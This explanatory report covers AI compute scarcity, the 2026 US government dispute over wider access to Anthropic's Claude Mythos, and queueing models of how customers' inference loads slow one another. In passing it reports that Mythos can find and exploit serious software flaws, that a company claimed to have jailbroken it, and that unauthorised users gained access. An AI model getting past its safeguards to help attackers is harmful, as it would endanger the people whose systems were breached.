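# Compute scarcity as a national-security constraint

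## What is computing capacity for AI, and who shares it?

Computing capacity for AI, or compute, means the chips, memory, electric power and data-centre space that AI models need, and the processing these resources deliver. A few large companies own most of it. They rent much of it to the developers of the leading models, who sell the use of their models to businesses, individuals and governments. Armed forces are among the users. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) reports that Palantir's AI platforms helped the United States and Israel strike thousands of targets in the first days of the war in Iran. When compute runs short, all these customers compete for it. The competition became a policy dispute in April 2026, when the White House opposed wider access to Claude Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, partly because officials feared that new users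 would slow the government's use.

### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and running it mostly means multiplying them by other numbers. An AI chip is a processor specialised for that arithmetic. According to the research group Epoch AI, the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power comes from Nvidia's and AMD's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and Huawei's AI chips.

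Developers use the chips for training and inference. Training produces a model. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, it can occupy tens of thousands of processors for weeks or months, according to *What is the AI compute crunch*, Scientific American's interview with the compute researcher Lennart Heim. Training is one long job that the developer can plan, and it runs day and night. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Demand for inference peaks when people are awake and working, and it grows with the number of users and how heavily each uses the model. Heim's rule of thumb is that ten times more people using AI ten times more heavily need close to a hundred times more compute.

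The unit of inference is the token, roughly a short word or part of one. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes two stages in handling a request. In the first, called prefill, the chips process all the tokens of the user's input in parallel and store the intermediate results in memory. In the second, called decoding, they generate the answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory again, which is some 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6, the Chinese model in Epoch AI's example. Doing this for a single user would be very wasteful, so each pass through the weights serves many users at once.

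Epoch AI works out how far this sharing goes on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Let $B$ be the number of simultaneous users, each sending 8,000 tokens and getting 1,000 back. The time to serve them all, in milliseconds and under ideal conditions, is about

$$t = \max(1.5B,\; 869 + 0.5B).$$

The 869 is the time spent reading the weights, which stays the same however many users there are. Going from 100 users to 200 lengthens the cycle by only about 5 percent. Above roughly 870 users, arithmetic becomes the limit, and doubling the number of users doubles the cycle time. Real racks are slower than the formula predicts, and Epoch AI cuts its estimate of a rack's output by more than a third after comparing it with benchmarks. But what matters for the rest of this report is the general pattern, in which extra users slow the others only slightly up to a point and much more beyond it.

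With inputs of 25,000 tokens, typical of coding work by AI agents, that point comes at 130 users instead of about 870. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps without waiting for a person, and its input may include hundreds of thousands of tokens of code and notes. Epoch AI estimates that all the Nvidia chips of the latest generation in its count, about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce 20 billion output tokens per second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000. The number of users a data centre can serve therefore depends heavily on what they ask of it, and a few hundred agents left running can use more capacity than a much larger number of people typing questions.

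### The path of one request

When a bank analyst asks Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to check a financial model, Anthropic decides whether to serve the request and how much computing capacity to give it. In March 2026 Anthropic told subscribers that they would reach their usage limits faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. A developer can also send a request to a smaller, cheaper model. Heim observes that companies have so far preferred such limits to higher prices, so during a shortage users tend to get a refusal or a weaker answer rather than a bigger bill.

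If Anthropic accepts the request, its software chooses the hardware. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), which draws on the prospectus Anthropic filed before its stock-market listing, reports that the company spent years on an "orchestration layer" that distributes work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at several cloud providers. Servers in a building that Anthropic probably does not own process the analyst's spreadsheet alongside other users' requests and return the answer token by token.

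A cloud company most likely owns that rack. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop two of the most widely used families of models, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and since May 2026 also from SpaceX. Google, by contrast, owns chips, develops models and rents capacity to outsiders.

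A developer that rents computing capacity decides whose requests run on the machines it rents, but the company it rents from influences how many machines it gets. The main companies Anthropic rents from are also its competitors, and Anthropic warns investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs". It has begun to lease data centres through other partners to depend on them less.

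The bank could also buy Claude or one of OpenAI's models through a cloud company's own service, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Azure. On these services, the cloud company decides whose request runs. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, a 2026 estimate of who uses the world's chips, Epoch AI points out that OpenAI takes a share of the revenue from Microsoft's service without operational control over the machines. Such services add roughly a quarter to the compute each developer rents for itself, so a statement about "Anthropic's capacity" can leave out a good part of the capacity that runs Anthropic's models.

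### Four things people call a shortage

The most obvious shortage is of chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers still wanted more. A finished AI chip also needs fast memory and packaging, the step that joins memory and processor in one unit. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) names these two as the growing bottlenecks. Heim also says that memory makers want to produce more but lack the factory space.

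A company can also have chips and nowhere to run them. Jack Hogan, an executive at the technology supplier SHI International, says power, cooling and networking are now the limit (Anthony, 2026, *Edge inference hits power and cooling limits, not GPU supply*). The chip company SambaNova sells air-cooled racks for existing buildings, arguing that new data centres take too long (Anthony, 2026, *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites*). SambaNova profits if customers believe this, but other evidence supports it. Heim describes gas turbine makers who, after a decade without growth, cannot multiply their output on demand, and Ma describes local campaigns in the United States against data centres and the power plants that feed them. Chips and power can be scarce at the same time, and which one delays a project depends on the site and the month.

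Secret government work has to run in classified cloud, meaning data centres physically separate from the public internet and the commercial cloud. An agency can therefore lack capacity for this work even when commercial machines are idle, because it can't use unapproved hardware for it.

Finally, a buyer may simply lack the money. Epoch AI estimates that the hourly price of GPUs rose about 30 percent over the first months of 2026. An agency with a flat budget could then rent about 23 percent fewer hours, even though the world had more chips. People who speak of a compute shortage seldom say which kind they mean, and the remedies differ. More money ends a budget shortage at once but does little about a lack of turbines, at least this year.

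### Nearly fixed for weeks, growing over years

Epoch AI estimates that the world's inference capacity, for a model of fixed size, grows about 3.4-fold a year, or roughly 11 percent a month and a little over 2 percent a week. Demand can grow faster. The number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, or 21 percent a month, and so has one estimate of the total for all providers. Epoch AI calls these proxies imperfect, since nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens come from large models and how many from small ones. Even so, a popular new product can add users within days, much faster than anyone can build a data centre.

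The delays start at the factory, where TSMC discounts its customers' most ambitious forecasts because it cannot afford to build a plant that then stands partly empty, Heim explains. Finished chips then need to be installed. The cloud company CoreWeave put the time from delivery to paid use at about three months in May 2025, and at "within weeks" by the end of that year. A new site takes longer. Knight (2026), in *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment*, reports that Positron AI, which sells inference servers, advertises 90 to 120 days from land and power to the first tokens with prefabricated modular data centres. This is a vendor's favourable case, and it excludes the time needed to secure the land and power.

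Much of the capacity still under construction is already leased. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports from the prospectus that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and by 30 June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Some of Anthropic's compute commitments start only between 2028 and 2031. Supply does grow over several years. OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later.

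Within weeks, only who holds the existing machines can change. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with computing power equal to about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The deal considerably enlarged Anthropic's supply without adding to the world's total.

### Three levels at which demands meet

The government and private customers can compete in three places, and a claim that private customers "take compute from the government" may refer to any of them.

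An agency's request and the bank analyst's request can run on the same rack, or wait for it, and heavy use by one can then delay the other within seconds. The formula for the 72-chip rack describes this case. Whether a delay occurs depends on how full the machines are at that moment. If the agency has reserved capacity (machines or throughput set aside for it alone), the bank's requests cannot slow it down in this way.

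Government agencies and private customers can also compete for the same developer's machines. The developer cannot give machines reserved for an agency to anyone else, and if it signs up many new private customers, it has less left when the agency asks for more. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of how a developer should divide its chips, quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also warns that leased or dedicated infrastructure may turn out to suit its needs poorly, so the pool is less flexible than the phrase suggests. The developer's management decides who gets the machines, over days or months, and a reservation settles the conflict in one customer's favour rather than removing it.

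At this level, government and private customers also compete for compute with the developer's own research, which uses a large share of it. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 38 percent in 2025. The rest covers free users, internal use, research and the development of new models. These are shares of spending, not of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and inference. A developer that lacks capacity for a government agency can therefore take it from private customers, or keep serving both and train its next model more slowly.

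The widest competition is for new chips and data-centre space. An agency that buys its own machines no longer shares a rack or a fleet with the bank, but it still bids against Anthropic, OpenAI and the cloud companies for chips from the same few factories, and for power. This competition affects prices and delivery dates over months and years. It also involves many more parties than any one developer's customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. One developer can therefore run short while there are spare chips elsewhere. But those chips are of limited use to an agency that wants a particular model. Claude Mythos, for example, can run on them only if Anthropic agrees to put it there.

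## Why did the White House oppose wider access to Claude Mythos in April 2026?

Officials told reporters they feared that hackers would get hold of a model that is very good at breaking into computers, and that Anthropic had too little compute to serve more companies without slowing the government's own use. The security concern led to a formal government order in June. The claim about compute comes from unnamed sources in one Wall Street Journal report, and Anthropic denied it.

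### What Mythos can do and who received it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It is a general-purpose model, but its skill with computer code makes it unusually good at finding security flaws and writing programs that exploit them. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mythos found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Mythos also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user account.

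The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites tests in which Mythos solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry suspected a marketing ploy. But David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI and had often criticised Anthropic, said people should "take this seriously".

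Defenders can use the same skill to repair software before anyone attacks it. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the dangerous uses while allowing the defensive ones, so it kept Mythos off general sale. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they would have a head start before other developers released equally capable models. It named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, but not the other 40 or more. Anthropic did not cite a lack of compute as a reason for keeping the group small.

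The unnamed users included some government agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Defense agency that intercepts foreign communications, was using Mythos by mid-April, according to two people quoted in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. One of them said other parts of the department used it too. Axios could not establish what the NSA did with the model, but most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems for weaknesses.

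Other agencies had less access to Mythos, or none. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing the model, and the Treasury was negotiating for access. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps banks and power plants defend themselves, did not have it, according to two people cited in Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). But the White House budget office had told six departments, including Justice, State and Homeland Security, that it was preparing protections so that agencies could use Mythos within weeks, according to a memo described by Gizmodo. Officials who spoke of protecting the government's use may therefore have meant these future users as well as the NSA.

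### A supplier the Department of Defense had blacklisted

While the government was seeking this access, part of it was trying to shut Anthropic out. Early in 2026 the Department of Defense demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance inside the United States or the development of fully autonomous weapons. In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually keeps for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The department then ordered military contractors to remove Anthropic's software from their military work. AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* reports that President Trump told the whole government to "immediately cease" using the software.

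Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge, Rita Lin, blocked enforcement of Trump's instruction. By mid-April Anthropic could not win Department of Defense contracts but could sell to the rest of the government while the case continued. An anonymous administration official claimed in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* that every agency except the Department of Defense wanted Anthropic's products. Even the department's own position was inconsistent. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said on television that Mythos was a "separate national security moment".

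Relations improved on 17 April, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The White House called the meeting productive and said it had covered the challenges of "scaling this technology", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). The phrase could refer to a shortage of compute or to the risks of having more users.

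By the end of the month, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies bypass the designation and use Mythos. Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* quotes one person describing the effort as a way to "save face and bring em back in". In the same week, officials were working to give the government more access to Mythos and objecting when Anthropic wanted to give companies more. The White House may have been protecting the government's priority access to limited compute, or it may have trusted its own agencies with a dangerous tool more than it trusted 70 outside organisations. The timing alone is not enough to tell which.

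### The proposal and the two objections

Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies and organisations access to Claude Mythos, which would have brought the total to about 120. The Wall Street Journal reported on Wednesday 29 April that the White House opposed this, and an administration official confirmed the opposition to Bloomberg that night on condition of anonymity. *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* (Lowenkron and Anderson) attributes the number of organisations and the objection to this official, but cites only the Journal and its unnamed sources for the worry about compute.

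The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* gives the fullest summary of the compute argument. Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and the chip designer Broadcom, but the added capacity would take time to arrive. Until then, the officials reasoned, each new user could reduce what was left for the government. Tangermann, in *The White House Suddenly Seems Pretty Terrified of Anthropic*, attributes the claim that Mythos would use too many computing resources to one Journal source, while Lowenkron and Anderson write of several. No one in the government made the claim on the record, and Sacks's view is known only from the Journal's account.

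On the day Anthropic announced its limited release of Mythos, a small group in a private online forum gained access to the model without permission, according to a person familiar with the matter and documents that Bloomberg saw. Anthropic said it was investigating. The reported breach gave officials some further reason to fear the security risks of expanding access from about 50 organisations to 120, since every new organisation brings more accounts that someone can steal or misuse.

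Vice President JD Vance also warned in April, on a call with the heads of the largest AI companies, that models like Mythos would let attackers disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. The Wall Street Journal described the call in May in *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, which Sarkari Forms reposted. The article presents the request to Anthropic as part of National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross's effort to address this danger, and does not mention compute. It also says that officials had *asked* Anthropic to hold off. No licence requirement or order prevented the expansion in April, although headlines described the White House as blocking or rejecting it.

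In its own comments, the White House did not confirm either objection in detail. An official told the Journal that the administration was balancing innovation and security while working with the private sector on a safe release. "Compute is not a constraint", an Anthropic spokesperson said in a statement printed in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, adding that the company was in "collaborative conversations" with the government about bringing in more parties.

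### Was Anthropic really short of compute for Mythos?

The officials' belief and Anthropic's denial can both be true. Anthropic could have had less compute than Google or OpenAI and still had enough to serve 120 organisations, by giving Mythos users priority over other customers or taking machines from its own research. Its outages and peak-hour limits that spring suggest it was short of compute elsewhere. The limits show that the fleet as a whole was under strain, but not that the NSA's use of Mythos was delayed.

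There is also reason for some caution about Anthropic's denial, because a company that is selling a product and raising money has an interest in saying it can supply that product. The Next Web reports that Anthropic was considering a new funding round partly to pay for the infrastructure to run Mythos "at scale". That would contradict the spokesperson only if "at scale" meant 120 organisations. It more likely meant a much wider release, which Anthropic had described as its eventual goal.

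To test the officials' claim, an outsider would need to know how many machines ran Mythos, how busy they were at peak hours, how much the NSA used and how much the 70 newcomers would add. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published any of these figures. The closest available figure is the up to $100 million in free usage that Anthropic offered the Glasswing participants. At the list price that applied afterwards, $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, $100 million buys 4 trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens. This suggests how much use Anthropic was ready to subsidise, but participants could buy more, and nobody outside the company knows how many tokens a rack of chips produces when it runs Mythos.

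The number of organisations is also a poor guide to how much capacity they would need. The seventy new users were few compared with the company's many millions, but they wanted to run agents over entire codebases. A single large software company scanning all its products could need more capacity than several hospitals or water utilities together.

Where the NSA ran the model also matters, and that is not public either. If it used the same commercial machines as the Glasswing companies, their requests could have delayed its own. If it used a classified cloud, private demand could have affected it only more slowly, by leaving fewer machines to set aside for government work. In *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, officials said that Wiles had authorised the NSA to keep using Mythos to get round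 the agencies' shortage of chips, since Anthropic's model can also run on older chips. This suggests that the NSA ran at least some of its work on the government's own isolated systems, though the officials did not say so.

If the government ran Mythos on a classified network, the compute objection to the 70 organisations is much weaker, because turning them away would not have added any chips to that network. Officials may have been thinking of the civilian departments that were about to join, which would probably have used commercial machines. The published accounts do not give this detail, and officials may not have worked it out themselves.

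### Access widened five weeks later

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, twice as many as the White House had opposed adding at the end of April. This would bring the total to about 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had first worked closely with the US government, the security industry and open-source maintainers for several weeks. The new organisations included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

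The White House's reason for changing its position is not known. Compute may have stopped being a problem. Anthropic had in the meantime agreed to rent the Colossus 1 data centre, so officials who had worried about the company's capacity in April could reasonably have stopped worrying by June. Or compute may never have mattered much, and the security requirements may have satisfied them. Anthropic's announcement discusses security at length. It says that the main bottleneck in cybersecurity had become checking, disclosing and repairing all the flaws that models like Mythos find, which requires people as much as compute.

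The government had also been securing the NSA's access more directly. In May, officials told the New York Times that it was finalising a classified contract with Anthropic for the agency. The contract left out the "any lawful use" wording over which the Department of Defense had fallen out with Anthropic, and it barred using the model on Americans' data. The White House wanted it to be a template for other companies. The officials did not mention guaranteed capacity, which is the term one would expect if they saw competition from private users as the main threat.

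### How parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 in June

In June Anthropic released two successors, Mythos 5 for cybersecurity and scientific organisations and Fable 5 for the general public. The two are essentially the same model with different safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). The administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to delay the release, an official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

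On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both models under export controls. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use them inside or outside the United States. The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic switched them off for all customers that evening, which it said was the only way to be sure of complying. Its older models stayed available.

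All the reasons officials gave concerned security. The official who spoke to Axios said another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, meaning it had bypassed the safeguards that stop the model from helping attackers. Later reports identified Amazon as one of the companies that had raised the alarm. The Washington Examiner reported a concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the flaws found with the jailbreak were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak.

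A week after the shutdown, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. The agency's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, were among those affected. A US official told the Economist's defence editor that the teams had access to Mythos only through Project Glasswing, so they lost it along with the other participants.

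As far as anyone has reported, compute played no part in the NSA's loss of access. Private customers had not crowded the agency out, since they had lost the models too. In April, officials had worried that companies' use of Mythos would crowd out the government's. The government instead lost access because of its own order and Anthropic's decision that it could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough. The loss also shows how exposed an agency is when its access depends on a programme meant for outside partners, and extra machines at Anthropic would not have changed that.

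### From an approved list to open applications

On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the controls, allowing Anthropic to again supply Mythos 5 to organisations on a list attached to his letter, and to their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 US institutions, government agencies among them, but did not say whether the NSA was one. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In April officials could only ask Anthropic to limit its users, but now the Commerce Department was choosing them, based on the risk of the model reaching the wrong hands.

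OpenAI received similar treatment. At the government's request, it delayed the broad release of its model GPT-5.6, and on 26 June it gave the model to a short list of government-approved partners. The officials who worried about Anthropic's compute thought its competitors had more, so the delay suggests that security fears alone were enough for the government to restrict access, at least by June. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Sacks warned publicly that limiting access to the best American models would endanger the strategy of winning the AI race through innovation. He did not want the government to decide who could use such models, whatever he thought of Anthropic's capacity in April.

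On 30 June the government lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide (Fortune, 2026). In return, according to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to cooperate with the government on protocols for its present and future models, and to report malicious activity. None of these conditions gives government users priority when capacity is short or requires Anthropic to reserve machines for them.

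In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. The NSA had taken a key role in the government's new voluntary programme for testing models, though the deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. Asking for models from more developers is different from asking for a larger share of one developer's machines, but the two are connected because an agency that can switch between developers suffers less when one runs short of compute or has to withdraw a model overnight.

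Anthropic widened access again on 6 October, six months after it had itself chosen about 50 organisations to receive it. Any security professional in its Cyber Verification Program can now apply for one of three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1, a later version of the model. The organisations in Project Glasswing move to a level called Specialized Access.

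## How does one customer's use slow down another's?

Customers of an AI company slow each other down when their requests need the same chips at the same time, and the slowdown is much worse when those chips are near capacity. In April 2026, officials reportedly feared that 70 more organisations using Claude Mythos would slow down the government's use of it. Whether they were right depends on how busy Anthropic's machines were, how heavily the new organisations would have used them, and whose requests ran first.

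### Loading the model and filling a batch

Chips must hold a model's weights in memory before they can answer a request. A frontier model is too large for one chip, so engineers split it across several. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashBoot*, timed the loading of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights that takes up 217 gigabytes on each chip when split over four. Common software took 45 to 117 seconds to load it, while their own method copied an already loaded model to other machines in the same rack in about a third of a second.

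A scheduler, the software that decides what runs when, groups requests into batches that share each pass through the model's weights. In older systems, a short answer kept its place in the batch until the longest one finished. Under the current method, continuous batching, a new request joins as soon as there is room, as Zou, Li and colleagues explain in *Vesta* (2026), a paper on a scheduler developed largely at the Chinese company Tencent.

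Whether there is room depends largely on memory. The users in a batch share the weights, but each has a separate KV cache, the store of intermediate results that saves the chips from processing the whole text again for every new token. If $B$ users each have a cache of size $k$, the weights have size $w$, and the chips can read $m$ bytes per second from memory, then one more token for everybody takes at least

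$$t = \frac{Bk + w}{m}.$$

*All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, works this out for an older Meta model with 13 billion weights, running on eight Google chips with conversations of 8,192 tokens. A single user gets a token every 5 milliseconds. With 16 users, each gets one about every 20 milliseconds, a quarter of the speed, while the chips' total output roughly quadruples, from about 200 to 790 tokens per second. At about that point the memory is full and the next user has to wait. Newer models store less per token, which is part of the reason why extra users slow the others so little on Epoch AI's 72-chip rack. If the older model stored one fifth as much per token, it could serve 64 users at 17 milliseconds per token.

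Providers can serve each user faster, but each chip then produces less in total. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) reports a test in which raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. Some companies now charge more for faster service. An agency that insists on very fast answers can thus use up capacity that would have served many other customers, even if it sends few requests.

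### Agents occupy memory while they wait

A request of 64,000 tokens takes up 10 gigabytes of cache on Tencent's Hy3 model, according to Zou and colleagues. Agents routinely reach such lengths because each step adds the model's answer and the results of its searches or tests to the context, the text the model has to read at the next step. *Lachesis* (2026) puts the peak context of an agent workload at 29 times that of a conventional chatbot.

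*Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real customers. It analyses more than 121 million model calls in four Microsoft products. In one of them, a research agent, the software made 89 percent of the calls without new input from a person. The median context grew from about 10,000 tokens to 68,000 by the thirtieth call. Microsoft keeps its models' details confidential, so the paper estimates memory use from the layout of a public model. By that estimate, about one session in a hundred would need more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia H100 chip.

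Most of this memory would sit idle, because the model was computing for only 5.6 percent of the time that the provider would have to keep the sessions' caches. The rest of the time, the agent was using a tool or waiting for its user. A provider can delete an idle agent's cache or move it to slower memory, but the chips then have to recompute or reload it when the agent returns. *TripleKV* (2026) describes a test in which up to half of the active agents, on average, were waiting for their stored context to come back. One customer's idle agents can therefore delay another customer's agents. Glasswing participants wanted to run agents over entire codebases, so memory may well have mattered more for Mythos than the number of requests.

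### The simplest queue

A machine's utilisation $u$ is the share of its capacity in use. In the simplest model of a queue, jobs arrive at random and one server handles them one at a time, in order of arrival. Job lengths also vary at random and follow an exponential distribution, with many short jobs and a few long ones.

Let $W$ be the average wait before a job starts, in units of one average job's service time. A new job has to wait for those already in the queue. On average there are $uW$ of them, because $u$ jobs arrive per unit of time and each spends $W$ in the queue. The new job also has to wait for whatever is on the server. The server is busy with probability $u$, and under the exponential distribution the expected remainder of a running job is always one full unit, however long it has already run. So

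$$W = uW + u, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad W = \frac{u}{1-u}.$$

The average wait is as long as one job at 50 percent utilisation, nine jobs at 90 percent, and 99 jobs at 99 percent. Zou and colleagues apply this formula to a group of chips running a language model and conclude that extra work adds almost no delay on a lightly loaded machine but a great deal on one that is nearly full.

### An invented example with 50 and 120 organisations

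These numbers are invented and do not describe Anthropic's machines. Suppose 50 organisations together use 60 percent of the capacity that runs a model, and a job takes two minutes. The average wait is then 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 job lengths, which is three minutes.

Now the company admits 70 more organisations. They are lighter users and together need 24 percent of capacity, which brings utilisation to 84 percent. The wait rises to 5.25 job lengths, or ten and a half minutes. A 40 percent increase in load has made the wait three and a half times as long.

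If each newcomer instead uses 1.2 percent of capacity, the average for the first 50, total demand comes to 144 percent of capacity. Every hour then brings 1.44 hours of work, so the backlog grows by about 26 minutes an hour and the average wait keeps rising. A job that arrives at the end of an eight-hour day waits three and a half hours. A better scheduler can reduce the work each request takes, but it cannot stop the backlog from growing just by reordering requests. *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* (2026) derives a condition that a system must meet under any scheduling policy to keep delays from growing without limit.

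### What happens if the government goes first

Suppose that a government agency accounts for 10 of the original 60 percentage points of demand, and that its jobs can interrupt anyone else's. Its jobs then wait only for one another, and the average wait is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11 job lengths, which is about 13 seconds for two-minute jobs. This wait stays the same whether total demand is 60, 84 or 144 percent. An agency with this kind of priority on shared machines would have little reason to care how many other customers the company admits.

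The other customers pay for it. If $g$ is the government's share of capacity, their average delay, including interruptions, is

$$D = \frac{1}{(1-g)(1-u)} - 1.$$

At 84 percent utilisation this gives a wait of 5.9 job lengths, compared with 5.25 when everyone waits in the same line. The increase is small because the agency is a small user. But if a crisis triples the agency's use to 30 percent of capacity and nobody else cuts back, total demand rises to 104 percent. The agency still waits less than half a job length, while everyone else's backlog grows for as long as the crisis lasts. If total demand is 144 percent and the agency is back at 10, the others need 134 percent of capacity and get 90, so a third of their work never gets done.

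The agency gets much of this benefit even if its jobs go to the front of the line but have to let the running job finish. It then waits 0.67 job lengths at 60 percent utilisation and 0.93 at 84 percent. Its wait now depends on other customers, but it never exceeds 1.11 job lengths however many there are. This is fine for short jobs but could be a problem when an AI agent runs for hours. However, such a run consists of many separate calls to the model, and a scheduler can usually fit in another customer's job between calls.

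The formula also understates the effect of interruptions, because it assumes that an interrupted job resumes where it stopped. *EfficientAgent* (2026) describes a real system in which the software suspends some requests when memory runs out and later has to recompute their caches. Frequent interruptions therefore add work to machines that are already short of capacity.

### Where the simple queue goes wrong

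The single-server formula overstates the wait for a large fleet. If ten machines share one line at 84 percent utilisation, the standard formula for several servers gives an average wait of about 0.3 job lengths instead of 5.25, because one machine or another soon becomes free. A company with many interchangeable machines can therefore run them quite full before its customers notice delays. This makes the officials' reported worry less plausible, unless Anthropic's machines for Mythos were few or nearly full.

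Agents undo part of this advantage. An agent's next request runs fastest on the machine that already holds its cache, but if the scheduler always sends it there, each machine ends up with its own queue. Zou and colleagues tested this on eight chips with an average utilisation of only 45 percent. Users waited 5.5 seconds for their first token, including 2.7 seconds of queueing. A scheduler that moved sessions away from overloaded machines cut the total wait to 3.3 seconds and the queueing to 1.0 second.

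Unequal job lengths make things worse too. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (2026) uses a more general model, in which job lengths $S$ can follow any distribution. The average wait, again in units of the average job, is then

$$W = \frac{u}{1-u}\cdot\frac{E[S^2]}{2\,E[S]^2},$$

where $E$ stands for the average. Squaring gives the longest jobs most of the weight. Suppose nine jobs in ten take 0.2 units and the tenth, a long agent run, takes 8.2. The average is still one unit, but at 60 percent utilisation the wait is 5.1 job lengths, nearly what the simple queue gives at 84 percent. A few organisations with very long jobs can slow everyone down about as much as a large increase in the total load.

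All these formulas describe long-run averages, but real demand comes in bursts, and a burst can keep slowing a system after it ends. In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent sessions on a small system with two Nvidia chips. At normal load, the system used a twelfth of its capacity for processing input, and the median request got its first token in about 0.2 seconds. They then doubled the arrival rate for ten minutes. In the hour after arrivals returned to normal, useful output was about 88 percent lower than without the burst, and the median wait for a first token reached about a minute.

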